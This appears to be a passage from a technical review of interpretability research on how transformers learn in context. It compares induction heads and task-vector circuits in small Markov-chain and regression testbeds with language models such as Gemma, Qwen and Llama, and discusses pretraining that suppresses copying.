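D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of five symbols in which each symbol depended on the two before it. Models with a marker attended to the marker and to exact matches, while models without one attended to exact and partial matches, where only one of the two symbols agreed. Both kinds of model came close to the Bayes-optimal prediction. So an induction head can carry out the Bayesian rule itself, even in short contexts, and near-optimal outputs aren't enough to tell which kind of smoothing it uses.

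### Tracing circuits edge by edge

The best strategy in these experiments was always to count. Gibson and colleagues gave a model an alternative by generating all its training sequences from a fixed set of ten-state chains, as in the testbed of Park and colleagues. The model could either count transitions or recognize the chain and recall its transition probabilities. Their transformer had two layers, each with one attention head and one feedforward layer, and a residual stream 64 numbers wide. Their main experiments used between 8 and 1,024 chains.

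To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a graph with 23 connections between its parts. For each connection in turn, they replaced the vector passing along it with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections with the largest effects formed a candidate circuit. They then disabled all the other connections at once to test whether the candidate could make the predictions alone, and tried adding and removing connections to correct it.

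They found one circuit for each of the four algorithms. In the two that use single-state frequencies, the first attention head averages over the whole sequence, and feedforward layers turn this average into a prediction. The circuits for pair inference and pair retrieval both start by recording pairs of neighboring states but use them differently.

#### The induction circuit

Pair inference uses a statistical induction head. In the earlier two-state example, ABABAABABA, the first attention head writes the previous state into each position, and the second attends to the five positions that follow an A. Averaging the states at those positions gives 0.8 for B. The second feedforward layer turns the average into the final probabilities and can also apply the smoothing.

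The traced circuit differs somewhat from the textbook version. Its first feedforward layer re-encodes the pairs, and the second attention head works mainly with that layer's output. Edelman and colleagues' model had no such layer. Gibson and colleagues consider the two circuits functionally equivalent, which seems right for the steps just described. But two small models can both have a statistical induction head even if their circuits differ in some details.

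The circuit needs very few parameters. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer that had to find the label paired with an item earlier in the sequence. They proved that, under idealized conditions, training could change the weights in only 19 independent ways, and they found that three of these accounted for the induction head. One makes each label attend to its item, another makes the query attend to the label of the matching item, and the third outputs that label. When they allowed only these three to change, training followed almost the same course. In a similar simplified model of the Markov task, Gibson and colleagues found that two parameters dominated, one for attending to the previous state and one for matching.

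The two studies differ on how long the circuit takes to form. Muşat and colleagues prove that the time grows with the square of the context length in their setting. Gibson and colleagues derive a time proportional to *N*/log *N* for sequences of length *N*, and confirm it for one kind of position encoding and plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, the optimizer in their main experiments, the time hardly depended on length when the model learned to predict every token in the sequence. With rotary position encodings, their formula failed. The timing evidently depends heavily on the task and the training method, so a testbed and a language model could share this circuit but take very different amounts of time to form it.

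#### The task-recognition circuit

Pair retrieval works in another way, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It encodes every pair of neighboring states, averages the encodings into a task vector φ, and decodes this vector together with the current state:

φₙ = (1/*n*) Σ λ(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ), summed over *i* = 1, …, *n*

prediction = ψ(*s*ₙ, φₙ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the state at position *i*. The first attention head and the first feedforward layer together compute the encoding λ. The second attention head attends broadly over the sequence and takes the average. The second feedforward layer is the decoder ψ, which holds the transition probabilities of the training chains.

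In the two-state example, a single number is enough to distinguish the chain that usually switches states from the one that usually stays. Let λ be 1 if the two states in a pair differ and 0 if they are the same. For ABABAABABA, eight of the nine pairs differ, so φ is 8/9. For AAAAABBBBA, φ is 2/9. The decoder can take a high φ as a sign of the switching chain and give B a probability of 0.9 after A, or take a low φ as a sign of the other chain and give B a probability of 0.1.

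This encoding needs the feedforward layer. An attention head can only add separate contributions from the two states in a pair, and averaging those sums leaves only the frequencies of single states. Those frequencies are the same in both sequences, so the circuit couldn't distinguish them without the feedforward layer. Edelman and colleagues' model had only attention layers, so it couldn't have contained this circuit.

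Gibson and colleagues tested whether the model uses the task vector in this way by patching. They ran the model on a sequence from one chain, X, but replaced the output of the second attention head with its output on a sequence from another chain, Y. The model then predicted as it would for chain Y, while still using the current state from the X sequence.

That last detail helps distinguish the circuits. Suppose the sequence from X ends in state 3 and the one from Y ends in state 7. An induction head averages only what followed the current state, so its output on the Y sequence would reflect what follows state 7. If the model depended on such a head, patching should make it predict the states that usually follow 7. If it used a task vector, patching should make it predict what follows 3 in chain Y, and the model did predict this.

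The vector also carried more information about which chain had produced the sequence as training went on. Decoders trained on it recovered the chain's identity relatively well, but not the pair frequencies. So in these models the vector appears to represent which stored chain is likely, rather than how often each pair has occurred in the sequence.

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit in a model trained on 32 chains. In models trained on 64 or 128 chains, the reduced circuit performed poorly by itself, and adding connections one by one helped only a little. Patching the task vector still had the expected effect in those models, so the vector's role is better established than the complete list of connections.

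### Where the outputs identified the circuit

Park and colleagues identified the four phases from outputs alone. Gibson and colleagues repeated this. Then, at each stage of training and for each number of chains, they separately measured how much the first layer attended to the previous state, how much the second layer attended to states that had followed the current one, and over how many positions each attention head spread its attention.

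| Algorithm suggested by the outputs | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state inference or retrieval | Broad | Little or no role |
| Pair inference | Previous state | States that followed the current state |
| Pair retrieval | Previous state | Broad |

These measurements reproduced the behavioral phase diagram. The induction pattern appeared when the outputs began to resemble pair inference, and second-layer attention became broad again when the outputs shifted to pair retrieval. The two single-state algorithms have similar attention patterns, so only the traced connections distinguish them. Apart from this, a researcher who saw only the model's outputs would have drawn the right conclusion about its circuits.

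The measurements also help answer whether an algorithm's circuit disappears when the algorithm stops influencing the outputs, which Park and colleagues had left open. Here the induction pattern itself disappeared. This may not hold in other models, because this one has only one attention head in its second layer, and one head can't concentrate on a few matching positions while also averaging over the whole sequence. A language model has enough heads to keep both attention patterns.

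#### When each circuit wins

The number of training chains determines which circuit the model learns. Below about 94 chains, the model learns to recognize them before an induction circuit can form, and above that number the induction circuit forms first. Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold to a race between the circuits, which they tested by changing how quickly each one forms. Slowing the learning of previous-state attention to a tenth of its normal rate roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second feedforward layer the identity of the chain behind each sequence made recognition easier and raised the threshold about tenfold. Across 64 random seeds at 94 chains, some models formed an induction circuit early and others still had none after 50,000 steps.

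Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the task-recognition circuit eventually replaces the induction circuit because it predicts the training chains better. Above about 7,000, the network can no longer store the chains well enough, and the induction circuit should remain. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from how the replacement slowed as the number of chains grew. A second estimate, based on the share of chains that models memorized, was about 5,000.

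Whenever the standard model changed circuits, its predictions for new chains became visibly better or worse. Its outputs were therefore informative about the circuit, but only because the task-recognition circuit could not handle new chains.

### Optimal prediction without an induction head

With a larger task vector and more varied training data, the task-recognition circuit can handle new chains too. A table of transition frequencies between ten states has 10² = 100 entries, so a vector with about 100 dimensions can hold all of it. The decoder can then read off the row for the current state.

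In the two-state example, the table has four entries. For ABABAABABA, AB makes up 4/9 of the pairs and AA 1/9. The probability of B after A is therefore (4/9)/(4/9 + 1/9) = 0.8, the same as the induction head's answer. But here the attention head averages all nine pairs equally, without matching earlier occurrences of A.

Gibson and colleagues tested this idea in a simplified network that receives each pair directly, encodes it, averages the encodings and decodes the result. This network can't form an induction head. With very many training chains and a task vector of about 100 dimensions or more, its error approached that of the smoothed count rule on both training chains and new ones. With few training chains, it memorized them instead, even when the vector could hold the whole table. A large enough vector is therefore necessary for generalization but not sufficient.

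They then returned to the full transformer and forced the second attention head to attend equally to every position, which makes the matching step of an induction head impossible. The usual four behavioral phases still appeared, including pair inference on new chains, when the residual stream was at least about 100 numbers wide.

This is a serious problem for inferring mechanism from behavior. The four phases characterize behavior in much more detail than a single learning curve, across different amounts of training and numbers of chains. Yet a transformer can produce all four with or without an induction head. If those are the two candidates, observing the phases gives a likelihood ratio close to 1, so we can't use them to determine which circuit a model uses. Several of the phenomena that Park and colleagues reproduced depend on shifts between these phases, so presumably they don't require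 an induction head either.

The result leaves the conclusions about the standard model intact, since that model was only 64 numbers wide and clearly formed an induction head. A wider transformer that was free to use either circuit might still learn the induction circuit rather than the task-recognition one. Measuring attention in wider, unrestricted models would settle this. Gibson and colleagues found the phases in many variants of the architecture and data, but they identified them there from the outputs, and the uniform-attention experiment calls that method into question.

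The resemblance is also qualitative, and the boundaries between the phases may fall in different places. More specialized behavioral tests might distinguish the circuits as well. For example, a test could change what follows the other states in a sequence while keeping what follows the current state the same. An induction head that attends only to exact matches should give the same answer. The task-recognition circuit averages over every pair, so its answer would probably change unless its decoder were perfect.

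### Comparing the circuits with language models

Gibson and colleagues suggest that their two circuits correspond to induction heads and latent task representations (such as function vectors), the two mechanisms that researchers have proposed for language models. They also note that nobody has found the circuit behind the latent task representations. The correspondence is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven.

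The closest comparison is *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, in which Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information moves between positions in few-shot prompts in Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google. They first tried a simple circuit in which each demonstration's answer collects information from its own input, and the final separator then gathers information from all the answers. This circuit is similar to the encoding and averaging steps in the testbed. To test whether it was enough on its own, they replaced the information on all other paths between positions with activations from prompts made of random words.

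On three of five tasks, the simple circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy. On the other two, naming capitals and capitalizing words, it kept less than 60%. Adding paths between demonstrations brought every task to at least 90% when the prompt had ten demonstrations. These paths let earlier demonstrations influence how the model represents later ones. In the testbed's formula, by contrast, each pair is encoded independently of the rest of the sequence.

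The difference matters most when demonstrations are ambiguous. Bakalova and colleagues asked the model to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, but seven of the ten demonstrations used verbs such as "put", which don't change, so they fit copying equally well. The full model was still 95% accurate, while the simple circuit's accuracy fell from 93% on ordinary prompts to 56%. Averaging independent encodings doesn't explain how Gemma handles such prompts.

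The averaging step fits the testbed better. When Bakalova and colleagues computed the final separator's attention to the answers using queries or keys from other prompts for the same task, accuracy hardly changed. An induction head would have attended more to demonstrations that resembled the query input, so queries or keys from prompts with different words should have disrupted it. Function-vector heads gathered much of the information from the answers, which supports the link between function vectors and the task-recognition circuit.

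Bakalova and colleagues didn't interpret Gemma's feedforward layers, so their results can't show whether decoding works as it does in the testbed. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) gives some indirect evidence that it does. In a small transformer trained on artificial tasks, the abilities to encode and decode a task emerged together. In pretrained models, the quality of encoding and decoding predicted how well the model performed the task. This correlation doesn't show which parts of a language model do the decoding.

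The mechanisms also appear in a similar order in the testbed and in language models. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads form abruptly in language models, while function-vector heads emerge later and more gradually. Between the two thresholds, the testbed's induction circuit also forms abruptly, and its task-recognition circuit gradually takes over. But with fewer than 94 chains, the testbed model learns to recognize tasks without forming an induction circuit first. Many pairs of mechanisms could appear in this order simply because one is easier to learn, so the similarity adds only a little support.

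The testbed model and real language models may differ in where task information appears. The testbed model updates its task vector at every position. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors from Qwen3 models tend to be effective only when extracted at the colon just before an answer. This difference might reflect the data more than the mechanism, because the testbed model has to predict a new state at every position, while a language model needs the task mainly where an answer is about to begin. A Markov-chain testbed with separators and occasional queries could show whether the same circuit would then form its task vector only just before an answer.

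The decoding step needs the most direct test. In the testbed, the second feedforward layer combines the task vector with the current state, and its capacity largely determines how many chains the model can store. If language models work similarly, some of their later feedforward layers should turn a function vector and a query into an answer. Disabling those layers should stop the model from applying the task, even though the function vector is still present.

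## Mechanisms found in testbeds and then tested in language models

Gibson and colleagues traced their two circuits only in small models, so the comparison with Gemma depends on experiments that another group ran for other reasons. Some researchers have taken a mechanism from a testbed to a language model themselves, either building it into the model or using it to predict where the model would fail. Others have given language models testbed-like sequences and disabled the attention heads they expected to matter.

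### Heads that match longer contexts

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, built a formal-language testbed called RegBench. Each sequence contains 10 to 20 strings from its own randomly drawn automaton, which has 4 to 12 states and one to four equally likely moves out of each state. Every move produces a symbol, and the model predicts each next symbol in the sequence. The test automata never appear in training, so the model can't succeed by recognizing a familiar language, as it could in GINC. Transformers clearly beat nine other architectures on RegBench, including the LSTM, which had done better than transformers in the original GINC experiments.

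The transformers formed n-gram heads, which are induction heads that match the last *n* tokens, in order, instead of only the latest one. In the sequence ABCDBEABCDBEAB, C and E each follow B twice, so an ordinary induction head favors neither. Only C follows AB, so a head that matches two tokens predicts C.

In a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. Together they could supply each position with the identities of the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to positions where those two tokens matched the latest two.

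The model's outputs also resembled those of a counting rule. Akyürek and colleagues measured the total variation distance between predictions, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from counts based on the last two tokens, 0.31 from the Baum–Welch algorithm, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. The closest match, at 0.16, was a small network that saw only the n-gram frequencies and learned how to combine them. A two-layer transformer was closer to counts based on the last token alone. The transformers were closer to a counting rule than to the true probabilities, which means they shared some of the rule's errors.

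The third kind of evidence is less clear. Probes predicted the frequencies of longer n-grams more accurately from transformers than from other architectures, but they also predicted more accurately from transformers whether two positions shared an automaton state. Since nobody ablated the heads, the case for n-gram heads in RegBench is weaker than for the circuits in the Markov-chain testbed.

### Building the heads into a language model

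Akyürek and colleagues then wrote n-gram heads into networks by hand. The attention pattern is fixed, and training adjusts only two matrices:

output at *i* = *W*₁*h*ᵢ + *W*₂ × (average of *h*ⱼ over all matching positions *j*)

Here *h*ᵢ is the vector at position *i*, and an earlier position *j* matches if the *n* tokens before it are the same as the latest *n* tokens. On RegBench, adding heads for *n* = 1, 2 and 3 brought RetNet and GLA, two architectures without standard attention, almost to the transformer's level. GLA's distance from the true probabilities fell from 0.62 to 0.21, compared with 0.20 for the transformer.

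They also trained language models with 340 million parameters, with and without the heads, on 7 billion tokens of natural text. The added heads replaced two ordinary layers, the second and the second to last. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Without n-gram heads | With n-gram heads | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-style transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | 6.7% |
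| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 | 4.2% |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 | 2.6% |

For the transformer, this means the geometric mean of the correct token's probability rose by about 7%. Longer matches mattered, at least in GLA, where heads that matched a single token reduced perplexity by just 0.7%.

The experiment shows that natural text contains patterns that n-gram matching can exploit, but not that the unmodified transformer exploits them this way. If that model had already formed effective n-gram heads, adding more should have helped little, yet it gained more than the other two architectures. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that models of this size are not good at learning the mechanism from natural text. The 6.7% gain is therefore slight evidence against a mechanistic match between the testbed and the unmodified language model.

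That may change with more training. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, ordinary induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, so a model trained on 7 billion may not have had time to form heads that match longer contexts. If larger models form these heads on their own, building them in should help less.

Another design from synthetic training, the Canon layer, has had such a test at scale. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, developed it using models with under 100 million parameters and then trained 64 language models with up to 8 billion. A Canon layer adds to each position a weighted sum of its own vector and the three before it:

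*h*ₜ ← *h*ₜ + *w*₀*h*ₜ + *w*₁*h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂*h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃*h*ₜ₋₃

where each weight is a learned vector that multiplies coordinate by coordinate. This gives the network directly what previous-token heads have to fetch by attention. In all four combinations of model size and training length, the worst transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them on an average of 13 benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the modified model reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 28% fewer tokens. The saving was similar in smaller models, so larger transformers don't seem to make up for the missing part on their own. The modified models also used a different position encoding, so some of the gain may come from that.

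An earlier comparison of models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, had mostly failed to show the benefit because the benefit was smaller than the variation between random seeds. The synthetic experiments therefore predicted a benefit that a fairly large test on natural text had missed, which is a good reason to use testbeds to choose architectures. But a component can be useful without resembling anything in existing models, and the Canon results, like the n-gram results, don't identify a mechanism in an ordinary Llama.

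### When small models form task vectors

A mechanism that forms without help in both testbed models and language models would be better evidence that the two work alike. Task vectors are a good candidate because researchers first found them in pretrained models and later in small models trained from scratch.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* used a three-layer transformer trained on linear regression with six-dimensional inputs. To extract a task vector, the researchers ran the model on a series of inputs and labels and recorded its hidden state at the latest label. They copied this state into a placeholder token at the start of a new prompt that otherwise contained only a query. They tried every layer and kept the one that gave the lowest average error across 50 prompts for the same function. With the vector, the error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for predictions that use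 no information about the task. But with one prompt instead of 50, the vector did no better than chance. This is a reason for caution, because a model answering a query has only one prompt.

Task vectors also depended on the capacity of the model. In deeper models trained on the same problem, the task vectors faded, and no single layer held a usable one. Widening the network's vectors from 64 to 256 numbers also made the task vectors less distinct. The researchers suggest that a larger network can approximate least squares in one pass, without storing an estimate of the task. On a task with discrete tokens, where the model had to compute (*ax* + *b*) mod 1000 for one of nine combinations of *a* and *b*, widening the network made the task vectors clearer instead.

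Models with and without a strong task vector can perform equally well on ordinary test prompts. In eight-layer transformers, ordinary training produced almost no usable task vector. Adding a training term that rewarded predictions made from a task vector alone produced strong vectors but hardly changed accuracy with demonstrations. Performance did differ on unfamiliar prompts. For example, the models with strong task vectors performed much better when the rule changed partway through a sequence of discrete tokens.

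The prompt's format also mattered. Language models usually hold task information at a separator, such as the arrow in "hot → cold". The small models formed task vectors at the labels, and only when inputs and labels alternated with nothing between them. When a separator was added, four extraction methods all failed. The researchers suggest that language models have learned what an arrow means from natural text, whereas the small models have had no such training.

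The mixture of tasks may explain why a model forms separate task representations. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes a second regression testbed, in which each input had 16 coordinates but only one of four fixed groups of four coordinates affected the label. A model that identified the group could solve a much easier problem. Early in training, the hidden states for all four groups overlapped, and the model's errors resembled those of regression on all 16 coordinates. As soon as the states for one group separated from the rest, the model began to solve that group as a four-dimensional problem. The same change happened later for the other groups.

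Patching supported this account. In the model halfway through training, the researchers replaced the hidden state in layer 5 with the average state for another group. This raised the error only slightly if the two groups' states still overlapped, but greatly if they had separated. By the end of training, every swap between groups raised the error. In contrast, a model trained on linear, sparse linear and leaky-ReLU functions learned all three without clearly separating their representations, and it seemed to use the same attention heads for each. Separate representations therefore seem to form when tasks require different computations.

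Both testbeds predict numbers. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied a classification task in which the answer can't be copied from the prompt. Three tasks assign different labels to the same 64 classes of item. The prompt shows four labeled items from one task, then a query from a class not among them. Accuracy rose in three steps, each with its own circuit:

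- The first circuit ignored the demonstrations and reached 30% to 40%.
- The second attended to the labels but not to the items they belonged to, and reached about 75%.
- The third joined each label to its item before using it, and reached 100%.

Minegishi and colleagues link the second circuit to Min and colleagues' finding that random labels barely lower accuracy in language models. The explanation is plausible, but it rests only on a match in behavior. It also requires a fully trained language model to keep something like the second circuit, which the third circuit replaced in the testbed model with one head per layer. A language model could keep it, because in models with several heads, different heads specialized in different circuits at the same time.

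### Predictions about task vectors in language models

Results from the second regression testbed suggested that a model first encodes the task and then uses this encoding to select a computation. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* also tests this idea on Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as finding the first noun in a sentence or applying a logical operation to two binary numbers. For each task, the researchers measured decodability, the share of hidden states that a majority vote of the ten most similar states assigned to the right task. Inserting the average state for the correct task raised performance by up to about 14% on tasks with distinct representations, but only by about 2% on tasks whose representations overlapped.

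They also predicted that fine-tuning early layers, where encoding seemed to happen, would help more than fine-tuning late ones. It did, as these averages show:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Word tasks: decodability | Word tasks: accuracy | Binary tasks: decodability | Binary tasks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
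| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| More informative prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

But better encoding alone doesn't easily explain the last row. The more informative prompt made the tasks even easier to decode than fine-tuning did, yet accuracy on the word tasks reached only 34.4%. Fine-tuning early layers must have improved something else too. The account allows for this, since a model can fail either to encode the task or to use the encoding, but allowing for both kinds of failure also makes the account hard to refute.

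Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, derived a riskier prediction from their testbed. They trained transformers with linear attention on regression prompts that had an empty token, like an arrow, between each input and output. Task vectors formed at these tokens, unlike in the three-layer transformers. Position encodings might explain the difference, since the three-layer models had none and Dong and colleagues gave every position its own code, but the two kinds of model also differ in other ways.

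In the linear model, the task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, so it should act like a single demonstration with some input *u* and output *v*. A gradient step on one demonstration gives a weight matrix proportional to *vu*ᵀ, so every prediction is a multiple of *v*. Suppose the task must turn *x* into *y* and also *y* into *x*. Then *x* and *y* are both multiples of *v*, so *y* = *ax* for some number *a*. Applying the matrix to both sides gives *x* = *ay* = *a*²*x*, so *a* must be 1 or −1. A single task vector should therefore fail on tasks that combine a mapping with its inverse, unless the mapping copies its input or reverses its sign.

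Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. In the mixed version of the letter task, for example, the model has to turn "a" into "A" but "B" into "b".

| Task | One direction: demonstrations | One direction: vector | Mixed: demonstrations | Mixed: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
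| "Go" to "going" | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | 89% | 83% | 83% | 73% |

The letter task is the clearest example, because demonstrations worked perfectly while the vector was right only slightly more than half the time. The vector usually produced the right letter, but about half the time in the wrong case. Copying (98% with the vector) and antonyms were exceptions, as predicted. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as a reversal of sign.

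But there is a simpler explanation. The researchers take the vector from the arrow after a final query. If that query is a lowercase letter, the vector may just mean "write this in upper case" and fail on queries that are already in upper case. Copying and antonyms would still be exceptions, because the same instruction works in both directions. Researchers could test this by checking whether the errors depend on the case of the final query in the prompt that supplied the vector. If they do, the failures are weak evidence about whether Llama shares the testbed's mechanism.

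Other results fit the linear model only loosely. In the testbed, a task vector performed much like one demonstration, but in Llama-13B it scored 85% on grammatical tasks, compared with 56% for one real demonstration. This doesn't refute the account, because a combination of ten demonstrations could be more useful than any one of them, but the testbed didn't predict the size of the advantage. The testbed results did suggest that inserting vectors at every arrow, instead of only the last, would help with mixed tasks. Doing so raised accuracy by about 1 to 2 percentage points.

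### Testbed-like sequences in Qwen2.5

Another approach is to give pretrained models the kind of data that testbeds use. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on sequences of random tokens. The tokens were arranged in a few fixed orders, such as *abc*, *bca* and *cba*, which followed one another at random. Since *c* is followed by *a* in *bca* but by *b* in *cba*, the model has to work out which order it is in. A harder version also arranged these groups into larger repeating units.

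All three models learned to predict the sequences. Induction heads in earlier layers attended to every token that had followed the current one, while some in later layers learned to attend only to those that had followed it in the same order. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter model lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance, so it may have had some other way to make predictions, or the induction score may have missed some relevant heads. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

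Another ablation links these heads to RegBench. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers disabled a single previous-token head in the layer before an induction head. The induction head still attended to tokens that had followed the current one, but its attention barely distinguished those that came from the right order. The previous-token head was evidently passing on more than the identity of one token. This result is better evidence that language models form something like n-gram heads without help than the perplexity gain is.

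The results also suggest that a language model can depend on different mechanisms for different inputs. On these sequences, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was useless without its induction heads. On few-shot tasks, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads hurt models above a billion parameters little more than removing random heads, as long as function-vector heads stayed in place. If both results hold for the same model, finding a testbed's mechanism in a language model given testbed data doesn't show that the model uses that mechanism for few-shot prompts.

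So far the evidence comes from different models and ablations. The Qwen experiments didn't exclude heads that also had high function-vector scores, so some of the damage may come from losing those. Running both kinds of prompt through one model with the same heads disabled would settle the question.

The researchers checked whether the context-sensitive heads behave similarly on ordinary sentences. One prompt mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a head that had adapted to the artificial sequences attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", and the pattern held across 32 such prompts. These attention measurements don't show that the model's answer depended on the head. Qwen may also have learned in training that the Alamo is in San Antonio,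 in which case it could give the right answer without using the earlier sentence.

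## Pretraining with copying suppressed or added

Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from finished models, which can't show whether a model needed copying to acquire its few-shot ability. To test this, one group pretrained language models on natural text while discouraging copying, and another added practice at copying during pretraining.

### Training that never rewards copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, call their method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary documents, but some positions don't count toward its training loss. Position *j* is left out if the same pair of neighboring tokens has already appeared in the context:

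(*x*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ) = (*x*ⱼ₋₁, *x*ⱼ) for some earlier *i*

The loss is the average over the remaining positions. In the Harry Potter passage, where "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter", the loss leaves out the second "Dursley" but includes "Potter".

HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also teaches the model to avoid repetition. When a token reappears, the only continuations that count are ones that haven't followed it before, so an induction head's prediction is wrong at every position that counts. HAPAX also excludes some tokens that a model could predict without copying, such as "the" the second time "of the" appears.

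The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, of which the rule excluded 31.7%. A stricter version, Thresholded-HAPAX, also treats similar tokens as matches, such as "National" with and without a space before it. It leaves out a position if both tokens of its pair have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.3 to those of an earlier pair. This version excluded 52.5% of the tokens.

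To test copying, the researchers showed each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24 and asked for the last. At the end of training, accuracy was 66% lower with HAPAX than with ordinary training, and 89% lower with the thresholded version. In a control model, the same number of positions per document were excluded, but at random. When the control's training stopped at 5,000 steps, it copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX at the same step. HAPAX therefore reduced copying because of which positions it excluded, not how many. Its copying partly recovered later, since the gap with ordinary training was smaller at the end of training than at step 5,000.

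Şahin and colleagues had first tried to suppress induction heads directly. When they penalized the heads' attention pattern on the training text, the induction scores fell, but the model still copied by attending one position away from the usual one, so a low induction score is not enough to show that a model has stopped copying. When they reset the weights of every head whose score passed 0.3, a model with 160 million parameters formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

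### What happened to few-shot accuracy

The main test used 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model must produce an answer instead of selecting it from the query, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. Each prompt had five demonstrations. Because some tasks have few possible answers, the right one often appears in a demonstration by chance, so a second version of the test excluded demonstrations containing that answer. The table gives average accuracy.

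| Tasks | Usual prompts: ordinary | Usual prompts: HAPAX | Usual prompts: thresholded | Answer excluded: ordinary | Answer excluded: HAPAX | Answer excluded: thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 15.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% | 19.1% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 18.3% | 30.3% | 39.9% | 18.3% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 10.0% | 12.4% | 21.4% | 12.9% |
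| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.9% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| Classifying or answering questions (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 0.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |

On the usual prompts, HAPAX and ordinary training gave nearly the same average. HAPAX was significantly better on 13 tasks and worse on nine. When the prompts excluded the answer, it was better on 26 tasks and worse on two. In a second pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, HAPAX scored higher on the usual prompts too, with 25.2% against 23.0%.

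The results with the answer excluded probably make HAPAX look better than it is. In sentiment classification, excluding the right label means all five demonstrations show the wrong one. A model trained to avoid repetition will tend to give the other label even if it ignores the review. The larger HAPAX model scored 86.7% on these prompts and 28.8% on the usual ones, which suggests it was mostly avoiding the labels it had seen.

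Tasks whose answers rarely repeat are better evidence. HAPAX raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.2% on past tenses and from 29.6% to 42.3% on capitals. Avoiding repetition may have helped here too, by keeping the model from reusing an earlier answer, but it can't supply the past tense of a new verb. Accuracy on most tasks also rose between one demonstration and five in all three kinds of model, so the models were using the demonstrations to some extent.

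As expected, performance fell on tasks that require copying from the query. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.1% when the model had to repeat the first of three listed words, and from 72.0% to 19.9% when it had to find a person's name in a sentence. HAPAX was significantly better on only one of these "extractive" tasks, picking out the concept from a list of five words.

The thresholded version is harder to interpret. Its average accuracy on the usual prompts was about half the ordinary model's, but it was better at translation and still named 29.1% of capitals correctly. Excluding more than half of the positions also removed much of the training signal unrelated to copying, and no random control excluded that many.

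#### The jump that didn't happen

Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to a sudden increase in later-token gain, the amount by which later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones. In two further pairs of runs, the gain in the ordinary models peaked at 0.45 nats after 1,600 steps and then settled at 0.42. With HAPAX, it stayed near zero and later became negative. Yet on abstractive tasks with the answer excluded, both kinds of model scored below 3% until about step 3,000 and then improved together.

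The ordinary models therefore went through the jump well before they could do these tasks, and the HAPAX models learned the tasks on about the same schedule without the jump. When Şahin and colleagues measured the gain only at positions that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump and didn't differ significantly from HAPAX. The jump seems to reflect the onset of copying, which helps at many positions in natural text.

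### The heads that remained

In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8 at some point in training, most of them abruptly. In the HAPAX model only one did, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the token that an induction head should copy, compared with two in the ordinary model. The usual score can't detect this because these heads still attended to the right place.

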